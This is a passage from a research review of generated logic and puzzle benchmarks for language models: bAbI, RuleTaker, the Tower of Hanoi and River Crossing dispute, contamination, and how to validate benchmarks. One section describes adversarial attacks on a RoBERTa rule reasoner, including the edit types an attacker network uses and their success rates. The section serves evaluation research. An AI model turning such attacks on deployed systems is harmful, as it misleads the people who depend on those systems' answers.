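They then built harder problems in RuleTaker's style, with only five to seven variables. A RoBERTa model trained on RuleTaker scored 98.7% on the ordinary test and 59.6% on the hard one, where guessing scores 50%. Difficulty may not explain the whole drop, since the hard problems also have a different mix of rules from RuleTaker's. Still, RuleTaker's 99% covers only problems that a solver can finish without trying out possible values for the variables.

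Training on hard problems helped, including on the easy ones. The table shows T5's accuracy after training on ten-variable problems from three different samples.

| Training sample | Easy test problems (%) | Hard test problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the easy extremes | 88.4 | 77.1 |
| Random, over the whole range | 89.7 | 78.7 |
| Hard band | 92.4 | 86.4 |

Randomly sampling problems was barely better than deliberately choosing easy ones. With about 150,000 hard examples of 5 to 12 variables, T5 averaged 93% on new problems of the same sizes. On larger hard problems, it scored 81% with 20 variables, 73% with 30, and 52% with 50, which is no better than guessing. Richardson and Sabharwal conclude that such models are far from learning a general algorithm. Length probably accounts for some of the drop, because the larger problems are much longer and some are longer than any text in T5's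 pre-training data.

### Attacks on trained rule reasoners

In an adversarial attack, researchers search for small changes that make a particular network fail, instead of choosing one property to change. Logic problems need special care because a small change can alter the correct answer. If someone replaces "Mark is smart" with "Mark is intelligent", a rule about smart people no longer applies to Mark.

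In *Logically Consistent Adversarial Attacks for Soft Theorem Provers*, Gaskell, Miao and colleagues (2022) ran two standard attack methods, which swap words for synonyms, on a RoBERTa model trained on RuleTaker. The attacks seemed to succeed 81% and 84% of the time, but the rates fell to 22% and 10% when a solver recomputed the labels. In most of the apparent successes, the swaps had changed the problem and the model had answered the new one correctly.

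Their own method trains a second network, the attacker, to choose among three kinds of change:

- negate the question
- delete up to three sentences
- replace up to three facts with rules that derive them from other facts, for example "Dave is big" with "If Fiona is round then Dave is big", where the text states that Fiona is round

After the attacker changes a problem, a solver works out the new label. The RoBERTa model had scored 99.3% on the ordinary test, but the attacks succeeded on 28.6% of problems with one attempt each, and on nearly half with 16 attempts. Random changes succeeded on only 10%. The attacks worked better on longer proofs, with the success rate rising from 19% when the proof used one sentence to 47% when it used three or more.

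Gaskell and colleagues limited the number of changes because, without limits, the attacker rewrote most of the text and fooled the network easily. It was then impossible to tell whether the network reasoned badly or had just never seen such texts. Even with the limits, the attacks don't fully separate these two causes.

In the successful attacks, the network often answered "true" if the statement in question appeared among a rule's conditions, even though a rule doesn't assert that its conditions are true. It also tended to keep its answer when the attacker removed a fact at the start of a long proof. Clark and colleagues had found a milder version of this second weakness by deleting one sentence at a time. The network correctly changed its answer 81% of the time when the proof needed the deleted sentence, and kept its answer more than 99% of the time when the sentence was irrelevant.

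Most of the attacks that fooled the large RoBERTa model also fooled a smaller version, which suggests that the weakness comes from the training data rather than from one particular network. Further training on the successful attacks raised the large model's accuracy on attacked problems from 71% to 97%, but a different attacker might still find weaknesses that this training did not fix.

### Current language models

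Developers of large language models rarely disclose exactly what their training data contains. Researchers therefore can't say which depths or combinations are new to a model, so they usually make problems bigger and look for the point where accuracy falls.

In 2025, reasoning models still failed in ways similar to the older results. Malek, Ge and colleagues took problems that are easy for people and increased the amount of computation without making the reasoning harder (*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, 2025). The best models of the time made errors in intermediate steps, relied on statistical shortcuts and had trouble with long texts. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that accuracy fell gradually as puzzles grew, then collapsed to near zero at a size that differed from model to model. The models also wrote less reasoning once the puzzles reached that size.

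Richardson and Sabharwal's measure of difficulty worked for these models too, at least roughly. In *SATQuest* (2025), accuracy fell as problems required more guesses from a solver, though more gradually for the strongest models. But *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (2026) argues that problems that are hard for a solver need not be hard for a language model. A model can also score misleadingly well on satisfiability tests by favouring one answer. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B answered "satisfiable" to 88% of the unsatisfiable problems. That benchmark therefore also requires models to give values of the variables that satisfy every clause, which a program can check.

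Recent models can solve much larger problems than earlier ones before they fail. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) compared models on logic proofs of increasing size. Every model did worse on larger problems, but Google's Gemini 3.1 declined only slightly and stayed nearly perfect even on the longest. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 declined somewhat more, and the slightly older GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell below 40% on the longest problems.

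*Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) gives an even sharper contrast on generated puzzles. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of 200 Snowflake puzzles, a variant of Sudoku. In October, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol solved hard Snowflake puzzles almost every time, usually in under a minute. The April puzzles came from an earlier version of the generator, so running the April models on the October puzzles would show how much of the improvement is due to the models.

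## Using generated tasks to test large language models

bAbI's designers assumed that a network would learn everything it needed from the training questions. A large language model has already trained on a huge collection of text before anyone tests it, and the tester usually just prompts it with a problem and perhaps a few worked examples. The model may know facts that the problem doesn't state. Its training text may have included the test questions and their answers. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and some can write and run programs. Each of these changes what a score means.

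### Outside knowledge

A model trained on text about cats can answer whether a cat is a vertebrate without reasoning from the text in front of it. PrOntoQA prevents this by using invented categories. To measure how much outside knowledge helps, Saparov and He also generated two versions with real categories, one with true relations and one with random relations, such as "All mammals are cats". They gave InstructGPT eight solved examples before each question.

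InstructGPT scored much higher on the true version than on the other two, where its scores were about equal. On the true version, lengthening the proofs from three steps to five didn't lower its accuracy. With invented categories, its accuracy on five-step proofs fell to chance when the context listed the rules in the reverse order of the proof. Saparov and He think InstructGPT's knowledge let it skip steps, so a test built on true statements overstates how well a model can follow an unfamiliar argument.

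### Contamination and fresh problems

Contamination is the presence of test problems, or close copies, in a model's training data. bAbI's questions and answers have been online since 2015, so a language model may well have been trained on them. The evidence for contamination is usually indirect. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Apple, reports that the models it tested did worse on the 2025 AIME mathematics contest than on the 2024 one, although human contestants did better in 2025. The 2024 problems had been public for longer, so some models may have been trained on them.

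A generator offers a simple remedy, because testers can produce new problems whenever they need them. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, released over 100 generators for tasks in algebra, logic, graphs, games and other areas. Each generator comes with a program that checks answers, since many of the tasks have more than one correct answer. Users can control three things:

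- difficulty, such as the number of points in a graph or the length of a word to spell backwards
- structure, such as the depth of a proof
- style, such as variable names and number formats, which should not affect difficulty

On the hard settings in 2025, the reasoning models o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 Mini scored 64%, 60% and 55%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, scored 40%.

*BeyondBench* (2025) also uses generated problems designed to resist contamination, and *TRON* (2026) extends the method to visual reasoning with 520 generators.

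#### Learning the template instead of the problem

Stojanovski and colleagues write that their method "eliminates memorization concerns" because no two generated problems are identical. This stops a model from reciting a stored answer, but the model may still have learned patterns in the generated problems, as BERT did with SimpleLogic.

Developers now train language models on generated tasks. Stojanovski and colleagues built their library mainly for reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a reward for each answer that passes the check. If a developer has trained a model on a public generator this way, fresh problems from that generator come from the same distribution as the model's training data, and an outside tester may have no way of knowing this.

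Some puzzles allow very few new problems. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. In the standard version, a generator can change only the number of disks, so there is just one problem with eight disks, and its solution was published long ago.

One sign of a learned template might be a sharp loss of accuracy when the problems get harder. Stojanovski and colleagues found large losses:

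| Fall in accuracy from easy to hard settings (%) | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 72 | 62 |
| Graphs | 34 | 30 |
| Geometry | 33 | 12 |
| Algorithms | 26 | 28 |

The models may be applying solution templates, but harder settings also tend to need more steps, and a model that makes occasional slips will make more of them in a longer solution.

Testing a model on tasks it was not trained on gives better evidence that it has learned more than templates. Stojanovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, on their algorithm tasks. Its accuracy on their algebra tasks rose from 24% to 53%, although this training included no algebra. A model that had learned only the templates of the algorithm tasks would not have improved this much. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on their mathematics tasks, its score on MATH, a set of competition problems written by people,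 rose from 48.5% to 58.2%. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, rose by only half a point, within the margin of error.

### Checking the steps as well as the answer

A model may answer a true/false question correctly by guessing. Its written reasoning can provide evidence that it didn't guess, and that reasoning is easier to check when the problem is generated, because the generator already has a proof.

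Saparov and He's program uses PrOntoQA's sentence templates in reverse to translate each sentence that the model writes into a logical statement. It then checks whether each step is valid, meaning that it follows from the context and the earlier steps, whether it uses exactly one rule, and whether it leads towards the answer.

Suppose the context contains "Fae is a cat", "Cats are carnivores", "Carnivores are mammals" and "Every carnivore is not herbivorous", and the task is to show that Fae is not herbivorous. The table shows how the program would classify several steps.

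| Step in the model's reasoning | Classification |
|---|---|
| After "Fae is a carnivore": "Fae is not herbivorous" | valid, one rule, leads to the answer |
| After "Fae is a carnivore": "Fae is a mammal" | valid, one rule, but misleading |
| After "Fae is a cat": "Fae is a mammal" | valid, but skips a step, and misleading |
| "Every carnivore is a cat" | invalid |

On five-step problems with invented categories, about 93% of InstructGPT's steps were valid under the rules used in the generator's own proofs, and about 6% were invalid. Most failed proofs first went wrong at a valid but misleading step. InstructGPT could apply a rule, but when several rules applied it often chose the wrong one, and the further it went down a wrong path, the less likely it was to return. A score based only on final answers would not reveal this. These findings are from 2022 and don't describe current models.

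Saparov and He also compared scoring the final answer with scoring the proof across their 48 experiments. The share of correct answers didn't match the share of correct proofs under the strictest standard, which allows no skipped steps. The match was much better when they accepted any valid route to the conclusion. They concluded that the final answer is a reasonable measure of reasoning on their test. This conclusion depends partly on the distractor they had added to block the shortcut.

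Final answers can be a much less reliable guide to reasoning on other benchmarks. Liu and colleagues scored 29 language models on both their answers and their steps, using problems that combine rules with arithmetic. On the easiest set, Meta's Llama3.2-3B got 33% of the answers right but only 4% of the steps. The answers are numbers, so a model can't guess between two options, though it might pick a number from the text. The scoring method may explain part of the gap. Liu and colleagues asked each model to summarise its reasoning and had a second language model extract the steps, so a correct but badly presented solution could lose marks.

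When the answer is a list of moves, a simulator can carry them out and stop at the first illegal one, so no one has to interpret the reasoning. *BeyondBench* gives an example in which Qwen3-4B, another small Alibaba model, attempted the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks. Its first 22 moves were correct, but the 23rd put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. The model continued with illegal moves until move 63, when it reported that all the disks had arrived, although the puzzle takes at least 127 moves.

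### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Apple researchers used this kind of test in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models four puzzles that they could enlarge step by step, ran each model 25 times at each size, and checked every move with a simulator. The dispute centred on two of the puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing. In River Crossing, several actors, each with an agent, must cross a river in a small boat. An actor may not be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there.

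On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy collapsed at around seven or eight disks. The researchers then put the solution method in the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out, but accuracy fell at about the same point. They concluded that reasoning models had not developed general problem-solving abilities and that current approaches might be reaching fundamental limits.

#### Was there room to write the answer?

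*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, argues that the test was at fault, first because some solutions were too long for the models to write out. Models produce text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and the Apple tests allowed up to 64,000 of them. A solution with *n* disks takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, and Lawsen estimates ten tokens per move. Twelve disks therefore need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, so a model could not write out the solution for 13 disks even if it knew every move.

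The Apple researchers removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks from a revised version of their paper. But length can't explain the failures on smaller puzzles, since eight disks take 255 moves, or roughly 2,600 tokens. Lawsen answers that models stop early because they misjudge their own limits, and quotes a model that broke off "to avoid making this too long". But with eight disks, the simulator typically recorded the first illegal move at around move 40, well before the models had any reason to stop.

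Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of a list of all 32,767 moves. Almost all the answers were correct, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. This shows that the models could give the method, but it is weak evidence that they could derive it themselves, because the program is a textbook exercise that has probably appeared many times in their training data.

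#### Puzzles with no solution

Lawsen's second objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. The puzzle can be solved for up to three pairs of actors and agents with a boat that holds two people, up to five pairs with a boat that holds three, and any number of pairs with a boat that holds four or more. The Apple tests used a boat that holds three with six or more pairs, and counted every answer as a failure.

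bAbI's generator can't make this mistake, because it looks up the answer in its own record of the story. A puzzle generator with only a checker can confirm that a given answer works, but it doesn't know whether any answer exists. Finding out takes a solver or a proven rule.

The revised paper drops the impossible cases. The Apple researchers say their conclusion still holds because most of the models had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves.

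*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) reran River Crossing with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles. The model reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

The number of actor-agent pairs is a poor measure of how hard a river-crossing puzzle is. With a boat for four, one pair can stay on board and ferry the others across one pair at a time. Every actor is always with their own agent, so the rules are never broken, and 100 pairs can cross this way in 197 trips. With five pairs and a boat for three, no such routine exists, and few sequences of moves work.

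#### Small errors add up

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also tested the length objection by asking for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. Success still dropped sharply at around eight disks. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, let a model make one move at a time and see the result before making the next. This did not delay the collapse either.

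These results don't show whether a model lacks the method or carries it out with occasional slips. One slip ruins a solution, so the chance of success is the accuracy per move multiplied by itself once for every move:

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
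| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0% | 2% | 66% |

A model that gets 99.9% of Tower of Hanoi moves right would seem to lose the ability to solve the puzzle between eight and twelve disks. Its accuracy per move stays the same, but each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves it must get right.

A sudden drop in accuracy on larger puzzles is weak evidence about how a language model reasons. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. Accuracy often dropped by more than 50% past a certain size. They propose that accuracy should fall gradually as puzzles grow if a model is really reasoning algorithmically, and abruptly if it is matching patterns. But by their own formula for the chance of success, a reasoner that makes rare mistakes would also fail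 abruptly on puzzles like the Tower of Hanoi.

Their test also shows that a checker can have faults. In one of the puzzles, red and blue pieces swap sides, and a piece may jump only over a piece of the other colour. The published checker tests only that the square in between is occupied, so it would accept an illegal jump over a piece of the same colour.

A constant error rate doesn't fully explain the Apple results. In one Tower of Hanoi comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but after move 100 with 10 disks. It could also make about 100 correct moves in that puzzle, yet failed the 11-move River Crossing puzzle. The Apple researchers suggest that River Crossing puzzles of that size are rarer on the web, so the models may have seen fewer of them in training. If so, the scores partly reflect how familiar the models were with each puzzle, an effect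 that generated puzzles were supposed to remove.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed how much the slips matter. They used language models to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. Each request covered one move. The program repeated the request until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other, and discarded answers that showed signs of trouble, such as bad formatting. If each vote is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes agree with each other, the right answer wins with probability

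1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

With 99% accuracy per vote and a lead of three votes, the chance of getting every move right is about 34%. A lead of four raises it to about 99%. Both figures assume that the errors are independent, which is why discarding suspicious answers helps.

Meyerson and colleagues showed that language models can carry out a long procedure reliably, and relatively small models without special reasoning training were enough. However, the researchers had already divided the task into steps, so their result is little evidence of whether language models could devise such a procedure.

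### When the model can run code

The Apple researchers did not let the models use tools. They argue that programs for these puzzles are well known, so running one would not show whether a model can understand a problem or follow a long chain of steps. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) measures how much difference code makes on a task whose solution a model can't have memorised.

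Each problem in the test has a hidden formula made of many terms, each with a switch and three input bits chosen from twelve. A term equals 1 if its switch and all three bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The formula's output is 1 if an odd number of terms equal 1. The model receives the first *g* terms and 32 examples of inputs with their outputs, and has to find the three bits in the next term. There are 220 possible choices, so a random guess is right less than 0.5% of the time.

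To solve the task, the model must calculate the known terms for each example and remove their effect. For instance, if the output is 0 and an odd number of known terms equal 1, the next term must also equal 1. The model then looks for the three bits that fit all 32 examples. The arithmetic grows with *g*, but the final search stays the same.

Koplow and colleagues designed the task to block shortcuts. The known terms don't help predict the next one, because the generator picks each term independently. The examples alone help little, since the earlier terms scramble the outputs. The team checked this with simulated solvers that had only part of the information, and none could solve the task when there were 31 or more known terms.

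They tested OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 with and without the ability to run code:

| Correct answers | Sol 5.6, no code | Sol 5.6, code | Opus 4.8, no code | Opus 4.8, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 known terms | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 known terms | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 known terms | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

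Sol 5.6 failed six of the 255-term problems when it could use code, and four of those failures were server errors. Without code, both models did little better than guessing, although they could solve 15-term problems of the same kind.

A further experiment on two smaller models shows that the improvement came from running the code. Koplow and colleagues let the models solve one step with code, then gave them the next step with the working program still in view but no way to run it. Both models scored no better than chance, even after three opportunities to revise.

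Without code, the test measures how long a calculation a model can carry out in writing, while with code it measures whether the model understands the problem well enough to write a correct program. Yang and colleagues found a similar contrast on bAbI when a logic program did the reasoning instead of GPT-3, though people had written the rules.

### Current scores and uses

A test can't rank models if they all get nearly everything right. Networks trained on the tasks had nearly perfect scores on bAbI by 2018 and on RuleTaker's standard test as soon as it came out in 2020. Harder generator settings can postpone this, but a test that every model fails can't rank them either. In the Apple tests, reasoning models and ordinary ones both did well on small puzzles and failed on large ones, so only the sizes in between showed the advantage of reasoning training.

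Small language models still make many errors on bAbI when they have not been trained on its tasks. *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (Spiegelhalter, Franke and Hutter, 2025) reports that SmolLM2-1.7B, an openly available model, scored 54.9% on bAbI with five worked examples in the prompt. Distinguishing between the strongest models requires harder tests, such as the long logic proofs on which Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.2 performed differently in 2026.

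Spiegelhalter and colleagues used bAbI to study how a model can learn a new skill without losing old ones, not to rank models. They trained SmolLM2 further on a mixture of bAbI problems and ordinary text, and tracked its scores on bAbI and on eight general benchmarks. bAbI suits this purpose because the model has plenty of room to improve on it and the generator can supply as much data as the experiment needs.

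They found that ordinary text had to make up only 5% to 10% of the mixture to preserve the model's general knowledge. They also added new names and objects to the generator, which raised the number of distinct problems per task from a few thousand to a few million. They then tested the model on names and objects that were not in its training data. Training on new problems worked much better than repeating the original 1,000 per task, even with the same total amount of text, which fits Tamari and colleagues' earlier results with T5.

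Generators also let researchers adjust the difficulty during training. Stojanovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to spell words backwards, starting with three-letter words and adding a letter whenever the model's success rate passed 70%. It learned faster than a copy that trained on words of every length from the start, and ended up more accurate even on the longest words.

Generated stories also help researchers study a model's internal workings, because the simulator records the correct state of the world after every sentence. Researchers can compare that record with what the model has stored, as Henaff and colleagues did with their network's memory slots.

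## What a pass and a failure each show

Weston and colleagues called bAbI "a set of prerequisite toy tasks", and on this view a failure is much more informative than a pass. They wrote that a learner that solves all twenty tasks "is not necessarily close to full reasoning", but that one that fails a task will probably also fail real tasks that need the same kind of reasoning.

### The prerequisite argument

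The argument has two premises:

1. Any system that fully understands language has each of the twenty skills.
2. Any system that has a skill passes the task for that skill.

A system that fails any of the tasks does not fully understand language. Passing them all doesn't show that a system does, because a system without the skills being tested might pass too.

Elsewhere in the paper, Weston and colleagues write that success on a task, as well as failure, should "unequivocally provide feedback" on what a system can do. This requires a third premise, that only systems with the skill pass the task.

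The first premise is hard to dispute for most of the tasks, because someone who can't keep track of which room a person is in, or work out whom "he" refers to, doesn't fully understand English. The premise is more doubtful for Task 16, on induction. A reader who learns that Lily is a white swan and declines to guess the colour of another swan has still understood the text.

The second premise has more exceptions, because several tasks depend on conventions that a fluent reader couldn't guess. Lee, He and colleagues (2015) point out some of them in *Reasoning in Vector Space*. When the answer is a list of possessions, the items must be in the order in which the person picked them up. A count must be a word ("two"), not a digit. In task 20, bored people go to the garden, so the label for "Where will Sumit go?" is "garden" even if the story says only that Sumit is bored. A network can learn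 these conventions from the training questions, but a language model tested without that training may lose points even if it understands every sentence.

### Failures with incidental causes

Although the yes/no questions of task 6 need the same kind of supporting fact as task 1, the original memory network failed them because its matching function was linear. The function scored "yes" separately against the question and the fact, then added the two scores, without comparing the question with the fact.

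A case with two rooms shows why this can't work. Let *q*₁ be the amount by which the question "Is John in the kitchen?" favours "yes" over "no", and *q*₂ the same for "Is John in the garden?". Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the amounts for the sentences "John is in the kitchen" and "John is in the garden". The network answers "yes" when the sum is above zero, so to get all four combinations right it needs

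*q*₁ + *s*₁ > 0 and *q*₂ + *s*₂ > 0

*q*₁ + *s*₂ < 0 and *q*₂ + *s*₁ < 0

The sums on the first line add up to a positive number and those on the second line to a negative one. But both totals equal *q*₁ + *q*₂ + *s*₁ + *s*₂, so no choice of values works. This is the XOR problem in another form.

The same fault lowered the scores on two other tasks. The table compares two versions of the memory network that differ only in whether the matching function is linear.

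| Accuracy (%) | Linear matching | Nonlinear matching |
|---|---|---|
| 6: yes/no questions | 52 | 100 |
| 9: negation | 71 | 100 |
| 10: uncertainty | 57 | 97 |
| 3: three supporting facts | 100 | 100 |
| 4: two-argument relations | 69 | 73 |

The network failed tasks 9 and 10 because it couldn't answer yes/no questions of any kind. Anyone who read only the first column might misdiagnose this as trouble with negation or uncertainty, because of the tasks' names. The prediction in the prerequisite argument still held up here, since this network would also have failed real questions that require comparing a statement with a fact.

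A model can also fail a task because it had too few training questions. With the standard 1,000, the best memory network failed the tasks on lists and counting. It needed 5,000 to pass the one on lists and 10,000 to pass the one on counting.

Lee and colleagues raise a more general difficulty, crediting a 2015 blog post by the cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux. When a network learns everything from questions and answers, a wrong answer may come from misreading a sentence, storing its content badly, or having too little capacity, and the score doesn't distinguish between these causes. Weston and colleagues could trace their network's faults because they had built it and could change one part at a time, which outside testers of a commercial language model usually can't do.

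### Passes by methods built for the test

Lee and colleagues analysed the twenty tasks by hand and concluded that eighteen involve a single relation, which they describe as one thing belonging to another. Mary belongs to the garden when she walks there, and the football belongs to Mary when she picks it up. Whatever belongs to Mary also belongs to the place where she is. The same relation covers the size questions, where the chocolate fits in the chest and the chest in the box, and task 15, where mice are afraid of cats and Jessica is a mouse. The other two tasks, positional reasoning and path finding, need more because a system has to track north–south and east–west as separate relations at the same time.

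Their system represents each person, object and place as a vector of length 1, and stores a sentence as the product of two vectors, which is a matrix. Suppose *f* stands for the football, *m* for Mary and *g* for the garden. "Mary got the football" becomes *f m*ᵀ, and "Mary travelled to the garden" becomes *m g*ᵀ. Multiplying the two gives

(*f m*ᵀ)(*m g*ᵀ) = *f* (*m*ᵀ*m*) *g*ᵀ = *f g*ᵀ

because *m*ᵀ*m* is 1. The result has the same form as a stored sentence and means that the football is in the garden. If the second sentence had been about John, with vector *j*, the middle term would have been *m*ᵀ*j*. This is close to 0 for two unrelated vectors, so the product would have almost vanished. For path finding, the system represents each direction as a matrix, with north as the inverse of south and east as the inverse of west. It then tries all 16 two-step routes to see which one leads to the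 destination.

Lee and colleagues' method scored 100% on eighteen of the twenty bAbI tasks, 99.8% on task 5 and 99.5% on task 16. They attribute the remaining errors to wrong or ambiguous labels. The best earlier results with 1,000 training questions were 72% on positional reasoning and 36% on path finding.

Lee and colleagues' score is not evidence of a general ability to understand text. A standard parser could read every sentence because the vocabulary is tiny and the grammar unambiguous. They supplied the rules themselves, for example that an object moves with its owner, and adjusted nothing using the training answers. Their method is therefore one of the hand-written solutions that Weston and colleagues had already set aside.

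If eighteen bAbI tasks need the same pattern of inference, a network that passes all of them has shown only one reasoning ability, across different wordings. Lee and colleagues concluded that it "could be dangerous" to judge a network's capacity by bAbI alone.

A method built for one test can still be useful elsewhere. *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (Smolensky, Lee and colleagues, 2016) starts from bAbI examples and develops the beginnings of a general theory of logical inference with these vector representations. The value of that work depends on the theory, not on the bAbI score.

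A system can also pass without the skill being tested, by using statistical clues in the data. Psychologists test theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe and intend, with short stories in which someone moves an object while another person is away. AI researchers turned these stories into question-answering tasks in the style of bAbI. According to *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* (2019), systems could solve the versions available at the time without theory of mind because of regularities in the data.

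Weston and colleagues wrote that the tasks "are not a substitute for real data, but should complement them", and that anyone whose method does well on all twenty should also show that it is useful on real text. They could point to the end-to-end memory network, which went on to do well on some real-world tests. But good results on bAbI tasks don't always carry over to more natural language. *Challenging Neural Dialogue Models with Natural Data* (2017) describes how memory networks failed on a version of Facebook's bAbI dialogue tasks with features of spontaneous speech, while a dialogue parser based on a hand-written grammar scored 100% on both the original and the modified tasks.

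### Construct validity

Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. If an intelligence test has high construct validity, someone who does well on it is in some sense intelligent, but if it has low construct validity, they may not be.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the idea to language models. It systematically reviews 445 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. It warns that weak links between a benchmark's tasks and the ability it is meant to measure can lead to unsupported scientific claims, misdirected research and poorly founded policy. It calls for better reporting standards and provides a checklist for designers of new benchmarks.

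Two checks that psychologists commonly use on tests also make sense for synthetic benchmarks. A test's scores should correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability, and should not correlate with scores on tests of different abilities merely because the tests share a format.

bAbI's yes/no tasks do badly on the second check. Weston and colleagues compared eight systems in full. Three of them scored at least 97% on each of tasks 6, 9 and 10, and the other five scored at most 71% on any of them. Yes/no questions, negation and uncertainty are supposed to be different skills, but the scores hardly separate them. One of the three successful systems was not a memory network at all. It was a more traditional classifier with hand-built features and outside tools for language analysis, and it failed nine other tasks. What the three had in common was a way of relating a question, a fact and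 an answer to one another.

### Matching a reasoner's answers and reasoning

Deduction is also hard to test for because it is a process, and the tests record only answers. With RuleTaker, Clark and colleagues showed that a trained network could reproduce a logic engine's answers, but they left open whether the network was "reasoning" and what that would mean for a neural network.

A calculator that always gives the right sum can add, however it works inside, but a test with a limited number of problems can't show that a system is always right. Two procedures can agree on every test problem and disagree elsewhere, as happened when Zhang and colleagues gave BERT problems sampled in a different way. How a system reaches its answers matters in practice because it determines which untested problems the system will get right. Researchers can therefore make progress without settling what reasoning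 is, by finding problems on which a proof procedure and a suspected shortcut give different answers.

Clark and colleagues deleted sentences one at a time and checked whether the network's answer changed, to map which sentences the answer depended on. On average, 98.7% of the sentences in a map belonged to the real proof, and the map contained 86.9% of the sentences the proof needed. For more than 70% of the questions, the map matched the proof exactly.

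One of their examples shows what an imperfect match looks like. The statement to judge is "The squirrel is green", and the proof needs five sentences from a longer text:

- The lion eats the squirrel.
- If something eats the squirrel then it is rough.
- All rough things are young.
- The lion sees the squirrel.
- If something sees the squirrel and it is young then the squirrel is green.

The network correctly answered "true". Clark and colleagues then deleted the sentences one at a time. Deleting any of the five sentences in the only proof should have changed the answer, but only two of those deletions did. Deleting a rule unrelated to the proof also changed it. A score based on answers alone would count this question as a full success.

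Deletion shows which sentences an answer depends on, but not how the network combines them. Other methods get closer to the process, and each has its own gap:

| Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Weights set by hand that solve every problem, as Zhang and colleagues constructed for BERT | Whether training ever finds such weights |
| Internal states that match the true state of the story, as in Henaff and colleagues' memory slots | Whether the network uses those states when it answers |
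| Written reasoning whose steps are all valid, as Saparov and He checked | Whether those steps produced the answer |

Researchers can narrow the second gap by changing a stored state and checking whether the answer changes to match. If a slot records that the ball is in the kitchen, and overwriting it with the garden makes the network answer "garden", then the slot affects the answer. For the third gap, they can alter a written step and check whether the model's conclusion follows the altered step.

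### Whether two benchmarks rank designs alike

Weston and colleagues hoped that bAbI would help researchers invent better methods. A benchmark can serve that purpose without measuring understanding perfectly, as long as the methods that score higher on it also do better on other tests.

The researchers behind *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* introduced the term "concurrence" for how similarly two benchmarks rank the same set of modelling approaches. A modelling approach is a network design together with a way of training it. Let *A* be the set of approaches, and pick one of them, *a*, at random. *P*₁ is its score after training and testing on benchmark *B*₁, and *P*₂ its score after training and testing on *B*₂. Then

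concurrence(*B*₁, *B*₂) = corr(*P*₁, *P*₂)

where corr is a correlation coefficient. The study uses two. Pearson's *r* measures how close the relationship between the two sets of scores is to a straight line. Kendall's τ depends only on the rankings. It goes through every pair of approaches and checks whether both benchmarks put the same one ahead:

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked opposite ways) / all pairs

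Twenty approaches make 190 pairs. A τ of 0.8, roughly the researchers' threshold for high concurrence, means the benchmarks rank 171 pairs in the same order and 19 in the opposite order.

The researchers compared 20 approaches published between 2016 and 2020 on 32 benchmarks, with six training configurations for each combination. Half of the approaches, such as BERT and RoBERTa, were pre-trained on ordinary text. The approaches generally ranked similarly across the human-written benchmarks, even when the questions looked very different. HotpotQA requires combining facts from several passages and DROP requires arithmetic, but the rankings on both were much like those on SQuAD.

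bAbI did not. Eleven of its tasks have answers that appear as words in the story, so the researchers could use the same networks on them. With 900 training questions, an approach often scored either close to 100% or close to chance. On SQuAD the twenty approaches are spread between 65% and 89%. A benchmark on which half of the field ties at the top and the other half guesses contains little information about which approach is better.

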